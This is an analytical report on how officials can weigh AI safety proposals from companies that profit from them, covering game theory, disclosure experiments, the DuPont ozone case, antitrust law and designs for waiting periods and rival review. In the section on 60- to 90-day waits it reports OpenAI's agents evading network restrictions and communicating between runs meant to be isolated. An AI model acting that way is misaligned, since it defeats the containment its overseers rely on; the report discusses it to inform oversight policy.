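The attorneys general did more than the jury to consider the complaint separately from Musk, who made it. California refused to let him speak for the public, but it pursued much the same question and obtained commitments on safety. The attorneys general's process had its own weakness, because they negotiated in private and never had to prove that OpenAI's original plan was unlawful.

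In a further case, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September on undisclosed terms. A Texas jury will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). A competitor may bring an antitrust suit over lost business if it can show the defendant's conduct also harmed competition, so Musk's companies can state their commercial interest openly.

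## Theory and experiments on learning from interested advocates

To learn how dangerous an AI model is, a legislator usually has to ask companies that will gain or lose by the answer. Economic theory identifies conditions under which the legislator can still learn the truth from them. Experiments suggest that people often trust or doubt such sources for the wrong reasons.

### Facts that a legislator can check

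Suppose a law will make the leading firm wait before it releases its next AI model. The right wait is 0, 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on how dangerous the model is, and all four are equally likely. The firm has run tests that show which wait is right. It can publish the results or keep them secret, but it can't falsify them, and it wants the shortest possible wait.

If the leader publishes nothing, a trusting legislator might choose 45 days, the average of the four possible waits. The leader would then publish a result supporting 0 or 30 days and hide one supporting 60 or 90. A sceptical legislator would foresee this and respond to silence with 75 days, the average of the two hidden results. But a leader with a 60-day result would then do better to publish it. That leaves only the 90-day result hidden, so the sceptical legislator responds to silence with 90 days and always chooses the right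 wait.

Now suppose a trailing firm has the same results and wants the leader to wait as long as possible. It publishes the 60- and 90-day results that the leader would hide, so even the trusting legislator sets the right waiting period.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, working paper 1985, journal article 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. It finds that a decision-maker who is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' preferences may not need competition. If the decision-maker is neither, competition is not generally enough. It works best when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as in the example.

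A trailing AI company often can't fill this role because it hasn't seen the leader's tests, especially those of unreleased models. Whatever its other faults, Musk's proposal to let competitors examine unreleased models would reduce this problem.

The two firms' interests may also coincide. If the wait applied to both and both wanted it short, neither would publish a 60- or 90-day result, and the trusting legislator would again choose 45 days. Competitors are therefore more likely to reveal a danger specific to one firm's model than one shared by all their models.

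Silence is harder to interpret if the leader may not have run the tests. If there is an even chance that it has no results, a silent leader is twice as likely to have nothing to publish as to be hiding a bad result. The legislator's best response is then a wait of (2 × 45 + 75) / 3, or 55 days, even though the leader's model may need 90. A law that made developers run the tests, or at least reveal whether they had, would make silence informative again.

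The legislator also has to know what the firm wants. If a firm in the middle of the market might want either a long wait or a short one, it could be staying silent to hide either kind of result. This is a good reason to make companies disclose their commercial interests, though they may then share less of their other information. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who earns more from some products than from others and reveals information to steer buyers towards the more profitable ones. If buyers can see how profitable each product is, steering no longer works, and the seller may reveal less.

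### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what AI companies tell legislators is a forecast or a judgement, which nobody can verify when the legislator has to act. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an interested adviser whose claims can't be verified can still pass on some information, but only vaguely.

Suppose the right wait is anywhere between 0 and 100 days, with every length equally likely. A trailing firm knows the right figure but always wants the leader to wait 10 days longer. If the legislator believed exact figures, the firm would report one 10 days too high, so the legislator can't believe them. But the firm can credibly report whether the right wait is above or below 30 days. The legislator then sets the wait at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 days for "below" and 65 for "above".

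The firm has no reason to lie about this. If the right wait is exactly 30 days, the firm wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 if the right wait is shorter than 30 days and 65 if it is longer. The advice reduces the legislator's typical error (the standard deviation) from 29 days to 18.

A firm with a smaller conflict of interest can credibly convey more detail. If the firm wants only five extra days, it can credibly distinguish three ranges, and the typical error falls to 13 days. If it wants 25 or more extra days, it can't credibly convey anything. An official who ignores every interested adviser therefore loses useful advice from those with small conflicts. The calculation requires the official to know how large the conflict is, but a trailing firm's expected gain from slowing the leader is uncertain.

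### Who pays to find the evidence

In these models the firms already know the facts, but in practice somebody has to pay to discover them. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked in *Advocates* (1999) whether an organisation should employ one neutral investigator or two opposed ones if it can base their rewards only on its final decision.

If a government hires one person to look for evidence both for and against a rule, that person has a reason to stop after finding strong evidence for it. Equally strong evidence against the rule would cancel the first discovery and leave the law unchanged, as if the investigator had found nothing. If the government instead hires two people, one for each side, and rewards each when their own side wins, both have a reason to keep searching. The pair can cost less than one investigator who does both jobs.

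Competing firms already have such rewards, since the decision affects their profits. But the rewards may be very unequal. In the earlier two-firm example, the leader could justify spending over three times as much as the trailing firm. So one side may document its case better only because it has more at stake. Advocates also have a reason to hide any evidence they find that helps their opponents.

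### Advice against an adviser's usual leaning

An official learns little when a trailing firm that nearly always supports rules on the leader supports another one, but would learn more if the firm opposed it. In the table, the official starts out thinking that a proposed rule has a 50% chance of being good. The neutral adviser judges rules correctly 80% of the time. The trailing firm supports 95% of good rules and 60% of bad ones.

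| Adviser | Chance that the rule is good, if the adviser supports it | Chance that the rule is good, if the adviser opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 80% | 20% |
| Trailing firm | 61% | 11% |

The firm's support is much weaker evidence than the expert's, but its opposition is stronger evidence, because the firm would oppose a good rule only 5% of the time, whereas the expert would do so 20% of the time.

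The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision-maker may prefer to consult a biased adviser. Suppose the official is initially 85% sure that the rule is good and will adopt it if that confidence stays above 50%. If the neutral expert opposes the rule, the official is still 59% sure and adopts it anyway, so consulting the expert can't change the decision. If the trailing firm opposes the rule, the official's confidence falls to 41% and the official rejects it. Seeking advice from people who share one's views may therefore be sensible, as long as one listens when they disagree.

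Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about a policy's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. The same argument applies to stock analysts. By the end of the 1990s, American analysts were issuing about 50 buy recommendations for every sell recommendation. Eleven of the 16 analysts who followed Enron still recommended buying its shares less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. Investors could learn almost nothing from a buy recommendation at that time, but a sell recommendation would have been a serious warning.

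The argument works only if the official has correctly identified the adviser's leaning. Ericsson's opposition to the Swedish ban on Huawei looked like a statement against interest, but Ericsson also had sales in China to protect. Meta's opposition to a general AI slowdown is not clearly against its interest either, because the slowdown might have restricted Meta too. If officials gave more weight to companies that appeared to act against their own interests, companies would have a reason to fake doing so, for instance by endorsing a costly bill they expected to fail.

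### Accusing a speaker of a conflict of interest

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) measured how much different criticisms reduce belief in a scientific claim. The claims were invented or unfamiliar, so that participants would have no firm opinions about them. One was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Participants saw some claims alone and others followed by a criticism, such as that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years. They rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale.

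The first experiment had 439 American college students and the second had 199 adults from an online panel. The table shows how far the average rating moved against a claim after each criticism.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
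| The scientist had a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The differences among the first four criticisms were not statistically significant in either group, and the last two criticisms had no significant effect. The researchers had expected flaws in a study to matter more than purely personal attacks, but the results did not support this. A company that opposes a rule can apparently do as much damage by pointing out that the rule's sponsor would profit as by finding a real fault in the sponsor's evidence, which is usually much harder.

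It is less certain that participants overreacted. Someone who knows nothing else about a claim has good reason to trust it less after learning that its author works for the manufacturer, and the experiment had no correct answer to show how far trust should have fallen. The best evidence of a mistake is that the consultancy mattered as much as the study's flaws. Without a control group, for example, the foot-powder study would be almost worthless, whereas a good study by a paid consultant would still be worth reading. But participants may have underestimated the flaws rather than overestimated the conflict of interest.

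Expert training does not necessarily solve this problem. In a 2012 experiment in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The physicians preferred better trials, but their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. This reduction was similar for strong and weak trials. A physician might reasonably suspect that a company had left something out of its report. But companies pay for most large trials, so physicians who distrust the best of these as much as the weak ones neglect some of the most reliable evidence on new drugs.

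### When advisers reveal their own conflicts

Officials often respond to conflicts of interest by requiring people to disclose them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with 147 students in a game about guessing the value of coins in jars. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and suggest a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high.

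Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators' average guesses in the three groups were about $14, $17 and $18. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew of the conflict, but not by enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration. As a result, estimators earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

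Advisers seem to have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice and because they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found support for both explanations in later experiments. It also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy.

Estimators may discount too little because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. In a doctoral dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their telephone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. People with higher numbers guessed later years, although the numbers were obviously irrelevant. A trailing firm that asks for a 90-day wait may similarly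 lead legislators to choose a longer wait than they otherwise would, even if they know why the firm wants it.

Cain adds that people tend to think of biased advice as deliberately dishonest, while research suggests that the bias is more often unconscious. People may therefore discount advice too little when the adviser seems sincere. This matters for executives with mixed motives, who may sincerely overestimate the danger of a competitor's product.

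Disclosure can also improve advice, as it did in three studies cited in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020). It seems to help when listeners can punish bad advisers or when advisers have reputations to protect, although some of those experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the advisers were lying. Estimators in the coin game had almost no other information and couldn't decline to play. Disclosure should work better in lobbying, because AI companies deal with the same legislators for years and legislators can consult others.

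### Too much trust in silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the kind of reasoning in the example of the hidden test results. A sender learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

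In theory, a sender with the highest number, 5, shows it. Silence then means at most a 4, so a sender with a 4 shows it too. The same reasoning continues down to 1, so a receiver should treat silence as a 1. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, but many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses hid their numbers more often. Receivers kept guessing too high unless they repeatedly saw the true numbers after guessing.

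People make the same mistake outside the laboratory. Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before its release, usually because they expect bad reviews. In a 2012 study of 1,303 films, the economists Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that withholding a film from critics raised its American box-office revenue by about 15%, compared with similar films that critics had seen. Some filmgoers evidently did not infer that the studio expected bad reviews.

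The evidence that people trust silence too much is stronger than the evidence that they discount accused speakers too much, because the number game had a right answer, unlike the foot-powder claims. If both mistakes are real, a company that publishes alarming evidence about AI invites questions about its motives, while one that has the same evidence and keeps quiet attracts little suspicion. A trailing firm that wanted a rule on the leader would then have to overcome an accusation of self-interest, and the leader could protect itself by not publishing its tests.

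### From students to regulators

Few of these experiments involved anyone who writes or enforces laws. An exception is a set of experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, published in 2019 by the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Michael Tomz and the psychologist Benoît Monin. Modest voluntary measures by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part. Small steps by interested companies therefore influenced even officials, although taking voluntary measures is different from endorsing a law.

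Research on lobbying groups also suggests that a speaker's identity may not always matter as much as it did in the foot-powder experiment. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientist Andreas Dür found that interest groups' arguments affected public opinion more than the groups' names did. Dür's participants had arguments to consider, while those who read about the foot powder had only a short claim and a criticism.

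No prominent survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 has tested how people react when an AI company endorses a safety rule. A useful experiment would tell participants, at random, that a leading firm, a trailing firm or no firm supported the same rule, and would also vary the strength of the evidence for it. If a trailing firm's endorsement reduced support equally whether the evidence was strong or weak, participants would be making the same mistake as the physicians.

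Unlike students and online volunteers, regulators have specialist staff and can demand documents and ask a company's competitors to respond. The FDA's answer to the oxycodone petition shows that an expert agency can judge a claim separately from the company making it. Legislators have less time and expertise, so the results from ordinary adults may apply better to them than to regulators.

Experience also helps only when people find out whether they were right. In the number game, the researchers could show receivers the true number after each guess. An official who decides how long an AI company must wait before releasing a model may never learn what would have happened with a shorter wait, including whether the rule prevented a disaster.

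## Judging a safety proposal whose backers stand to gain

Officials may never learn whether a safety rule worked, so they have to examine it carefully before adopting it. Who proposed a 60-day wait doesn't affect whether it gives evaluators enough time to find a dangerous flaw. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who accepted that Amodei was sincere in September but thought his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker may be right on both points, but neither Amodei's sincerity nor his business interest shows whether the proposals would work.

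A backer's motive matters when an official has to take its word. If a trailing firm submits test results that anyone can repeat, officials can check them whatever its motive. But they should give less weight to the firm's own estimate of how much harm the leader's model will do. They should also read its draft of the rule closely, because the firm chose every number in it and may have left out an end date.

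### DuPont and the ozone treaty

In the 1970s DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont advertised in June 1975 that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Two weeks later a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish", according to *Du Pont*, a critical account by campaigners. In 1980 the company helped start an industry alliance against regulation.

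DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs in 1986, the year after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs. In March 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont promised to stop making them altogether.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the Montreal Protocol, along with the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and the treaty offered DuPont and a few other producers a more profitable market in substitutes. Unlike an American law, it would also bind foreign competitors such as Britain's ICI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* adds that executives expected limits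 on supply to raise the price of the remaining CFCs. A DuPont manager said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

How much DuPont gained is disputed. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected that production quotas could give CFC makers $1.8 billion to $7.2 billion in extra profit by 2000. But Congress began taxing CFCs in 1990, at $1.37 a pound for the main types, which took part of that profit. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and many customers didn't buy its substitutes. The treaty's technical advisers estimated in 1999 that conservation and unrelated technologies, such as cleaning circuit boards with water, had replaced about 80% of the CFCs that people would otherwise have used.

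DuPont didn't control the timetable either. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. Governments later set an even earlier deadline for industrial countries, the start of 1996, and no such disruption followed. Falkner (2005) asks whether corporations had gained pervasive, even hegemonic influence over ozone policy. The earlier deadline suggests DuPont's influence had limits.

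The treaty greatly benefited the public. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Rejecting the treaty because DuPont would profit would have been a serious mistake, as would trusting DuPont's view of the science in 1975. The American tax was a better response to the company's financial interest because it reduced the producers' windfall and gave customers another reason to stop using CFCs.

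The DuPont case is only a partial guide to AI. DuPont was a leading firm restricting its own product, and its gain came mostly from customers, whereas a trailing AI company would gain at the leader's expense.

### How courts and agencies handle interested parties

American competition law protects companies that petition the government or sue, unless the petition or suit is a sham. The Supreme Court defined a sham lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). Columbia and seven other film studios had sued a hotel operator for renting videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. The operator, which also wanted to sell its video system to other hotels, replied that the suit was a sham meant to suppress a competitor.

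The studios lost their copyright claim, but the Supreme Court held that the suit wasn't a sham, because a reasonable litigant could have expected to win. A court considers intent only if a claim is baseless. It then asks whether the company was using the legal process itself, rather than the result, to hurt a competitor. A trailing firm that seeks a 90-day wait because it will slow the leader wants the result, so its request isn't a sham, unlike hopeless objections filed to keep the leader's lawyers busy.

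It also makes sense for legislators to consider a proposal's merits before its backers' motives, but they need a higher standard than the sham test. Courts use that test to decide whether to punish a company for asking for a rule, and a proposal can easily pass it and still be bad policy.

Merger reviewers have a more practical method. In guidelines that applied from 2010 to 2023, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they did not routinely rely on competitors' overall views of a merger. If a merger raises prices, competitors usually gain because they can charge more too. A competitor that complains may fear that the merged firm will charge less or offer a better product, which would benefit customers. But the agencies did use facts from competitors, such as their costs, capacity and lost sales. An official could similarly use a trailing AI company's incident reports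 and test results while giving little weight to its opinion of the leader.

Carpenter and the historian David Moss set standards of proof for claims of regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, in enough detail that others can dispute it. They should then show that policy shifted from this towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. If DuPont captured the ozone treaty at all, it was weak capture.

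For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how companies could influence AI policy. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics, nine control of information, seven the industry's social status, and seven the media. Most of these channels are harder to see than a lobbyist's draft. The experts mainly feared that companies would obtain weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The list is useful for finding influence, but it can't show that a company used any of these channels to burden a competitor.

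### Five questions

Together these methods suggest a sequence of questions that an official could ask about any proposal:

1. What harm would the rule prevent, and whose evidence shows this?
2. Who bears the cost now, and who will bear it in two years?
3. Would the backer accept the same rule if it became the leading firm?
4. Could another design provide the same safety with less effect on competition?
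5. Who controls the evidence, the trigger and the end date?

The official should first consider the harm the rule is meant to prevent, because a rule that prevents nothing is useless however well it is designed. They should also consider the rule's effects two years ahead, because companies' rankings in AI can change within weeks, while a law may last for decades.

Asking whether the backer would accept the rule if it were the leader can expose a narrowly targeted proposal. In the earlier two-firm example, the targeted rule gained the trailing firm 192 and cost the leader 633. Suppose the rule instead covers whichever firm leads in two years. A trailing firm with a 10% chance of leading by then expects to gain about 110, while one with a 30% chance expects to lose about 56. A trailing firm that cares only about profit should therefore oppose the rule if it thinks its chance of leading is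 above the break-even point of 23%. If a firm with those odds supports the rule anyway, that is some evidence that it cares about safety. A firm's refusal would not show that the rule is bad.

The question of control often gets too little attention. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict standard for AI companies that claim to be under control. A company should name the person who decides, say when the arrangement took effect, publish a number that others can measure, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. A legislator can demand the same of a proposed rule. The White House accord is weak by that standard because its request to companies, in Basu's summary, is "police yourselves".

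### A compute threshold

A law might require safety tests of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This rule would be reasonable on safety grounds, even though it would miss dangerous smaller models, because the evidence linking computing power to capability doesn't depend on trusting the law's backers.

A rule that applies above a computing threshold imposes costs first on the firms that spend the most on training. If every firm's computing power grows fourfold a year, a trailing firm with at least one-sixteenth of the leader's will reach a fixed threshold within two years of the leader. A trailing firm that backs a fixed threshold will therefore probably have to obey the rule soon, but one that wants the threshold to rise with the leader's budget may not.

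The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering its thresholds is bad for safety because training keeps getting more efficient. The official who reviews the thresholds should be able to raise or lower them, and to apply the rules to a smaller model if tests show it is dangerous. Firms near a lower threshold could face only a cheap initial test, with heavier duties if the test revealed a danger.

Developers control the evidence because they count their own computing operations. An auditor could check the count against the number of chips a developer used and how long the chips ran. The law should also require the threshold to be public and any change to it to be explained in writing, so that competitors can challenge a change that suits one firm.

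### A 60- to 90-day wait between generations

Amodei's proposal would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could then extend the wait substantially, according to the passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

Some of the best evidence for the wait comes from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents evaded network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel, write that engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Two months would fit within the proposed legal wait but not within the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. One incident can't establish how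 long the wait should be, but this one shows that serious problems can take weeks to understand.

The wait would also delay dangerous capabilities, though by less than Amodei hoped. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. Lifland, who works on that project, estimated the delay to two other milestones.

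| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

These estimates come from the same project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland describes his as highly uncertain. But they all fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The criticism is fair if the aim is to gain time before superintelligence, but a short wait can still be worthwhile if evaluators use it to find faults.

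The effect on competition depends on which models the law covers. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait lengthened a 180-day generation to 225 days. Suppose one firm trails the leader by 180 days. If the law covers only models more capable than any other, the trailing firm doesn't wait, and its lag shrinks to 45 days after three generations, which take just under two years. If the law covers every model above a fixed level of capability, both firms wait and the lag remains 180 days.

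The fixed level is also safer. A model doesn't become safe to use in research because a competitor has already built an equally capable one. Evaluators might be able to check the second model faster using what they learned from the first, so the law could allow a shorter wait when they show that they can.

Anthropic was at or near the front when it proposed the wait, so it has accepted a rule that would bind a leader. Musk endorsed the September essay, not this more specific proposal, and he should say whether SpaceXAI would wait under a fixed trigger. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors didn't seem to think the plan would hurt the company. But we can't tell from one morning's rise whether they expected a small cost to Anthropic, a larger cost to its competitors or a better reputation.

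A backer may also gain from clauses unrelated to the wait. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability. A leading firm that mainly wanted legal protection would ask for the opposite. Legislators should still compare these statements with any bill Anthropic drafts, because its October draft would have overridden some state laws.

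Lifland would prefer a longer wait and also favours limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. A fixed limit would first constrain the firms with the most computing power. A limit set as a share of each firm's computing power would affect competitors more evenly, but it would let the largest firm do the most research.

The end date also needs redesign. Evaluators have little power if the wait ends automatically, but competitors can lobby for extensions if an agency can grant them at will. The law could set a minimum of 60 days, require a completed evaluation, and let the agency extend the wait beyond 90 days only if it published a specific finding of danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long others take to check it. If checks regularly took 80 days, a 60-day minimum would be too short.

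### Review by competitors before release

Musk's proposal for competitors to examine new models has become more detailed since the summer. In July he wanted the government to act only if a company had raised a security problem that the developer wasn't fixing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he suggested a shared set of safety tests for xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies. He said this would be better than "grading your own homework", Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan*.

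The idea has safety value. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that joint testing can find problems that one company's staff consistently miss, as it did when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Every developer would face the same delay, but trailing firms would learn the most. If SpaceXAI took the lead, its rivals would gain that advantage instead. Musk included his own company in the plan, which suggests that he would still accept the rule if it were ahead. In July, however, xAI was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, through which six other companies share information about threats. Joining would be an easy way to show willingness to cooperate, because members don't have to share unreleased models.

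The main weakness is that competitors would help decide when a model is safe. For example, in 1980 a private fire-safety association in the United States considered whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and a maker of plastic conduit sued. The jury found that Allied had genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic was unsafe, but had subverted the association's process. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the legal protection for petitioning the government did not cover this conduct.

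Allied had mixed motives, and its safety concern may have been valid. The procedure was at fault because it let a competitor recruit enough voters to decide the result. Giving each AI company a veto would be even riskier. If seven competitors reviewed a safe model and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be 52%. Rosenbacke and colleagues approvingly cite rocket launches, where a "no-go" from any station stops the countdown, but the people at those stations all want the launch to succeed.

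A safer design would use competitors' expertise without giving them access or vetoes. Competitors would write tests, and an independent laboratory would run them and send back only a list of failures. Some tests should stay secret until the review, since a developer could train its model to pass any it had seen. A competitor that objected would have to submit evidence by a fixed date, and a public official would decide. The official could publish how often each company's objections proved correct, which would discourage weak ones.

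Finding an independent laboratory may be difficult. Olson reports that industry sceptics object to the testing organisation METR because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Competitors could be allowed to challenge the choice of laboratory, as long as none of them could make the choice alone.

### When companies agree to pause together

AI companies could also agree to pause without waiting for legislation, but American competition law may forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but automatically condemn a few kinds, including most agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause could look like one of these, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

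Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 a professional society defended its rule against engineers competing on price by arguing to the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had not bought or sold anything. But a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages, and a promise of leniency from federal officials wouldn't stop state attorneys general from suing.

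The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but companies have little assurance that their competitors will stop too. A contract between the companies gives more assurance but carries the greatest legal risk. Felstead considers separate contracts with the same auditor more defensible, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

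Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Details that make a pause credible, such as commitments, inspections and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement. The delays that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn are legally safer because each company appears to have acted alone.

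There are good reasons not to exempt AI companies from competition law altogether. Olson reports that David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could lock in their lead. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance on when they would weigh a safety agreement's benefits instead of condemning it automatically. In 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened an inquiry into new ones.

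A law that ordered developers to stop at specified levels of capability would mostly avoid the competition-law problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Companies may lobby together for such a law even if they expect to profit from it, although they might break competition law by agreeing privately to do the same thing. The distinction makes sense because Congress would have to decide in public who must stop, who checks compliance and when work resumes, whereas under a private agreement the companies would decide these things themselves.
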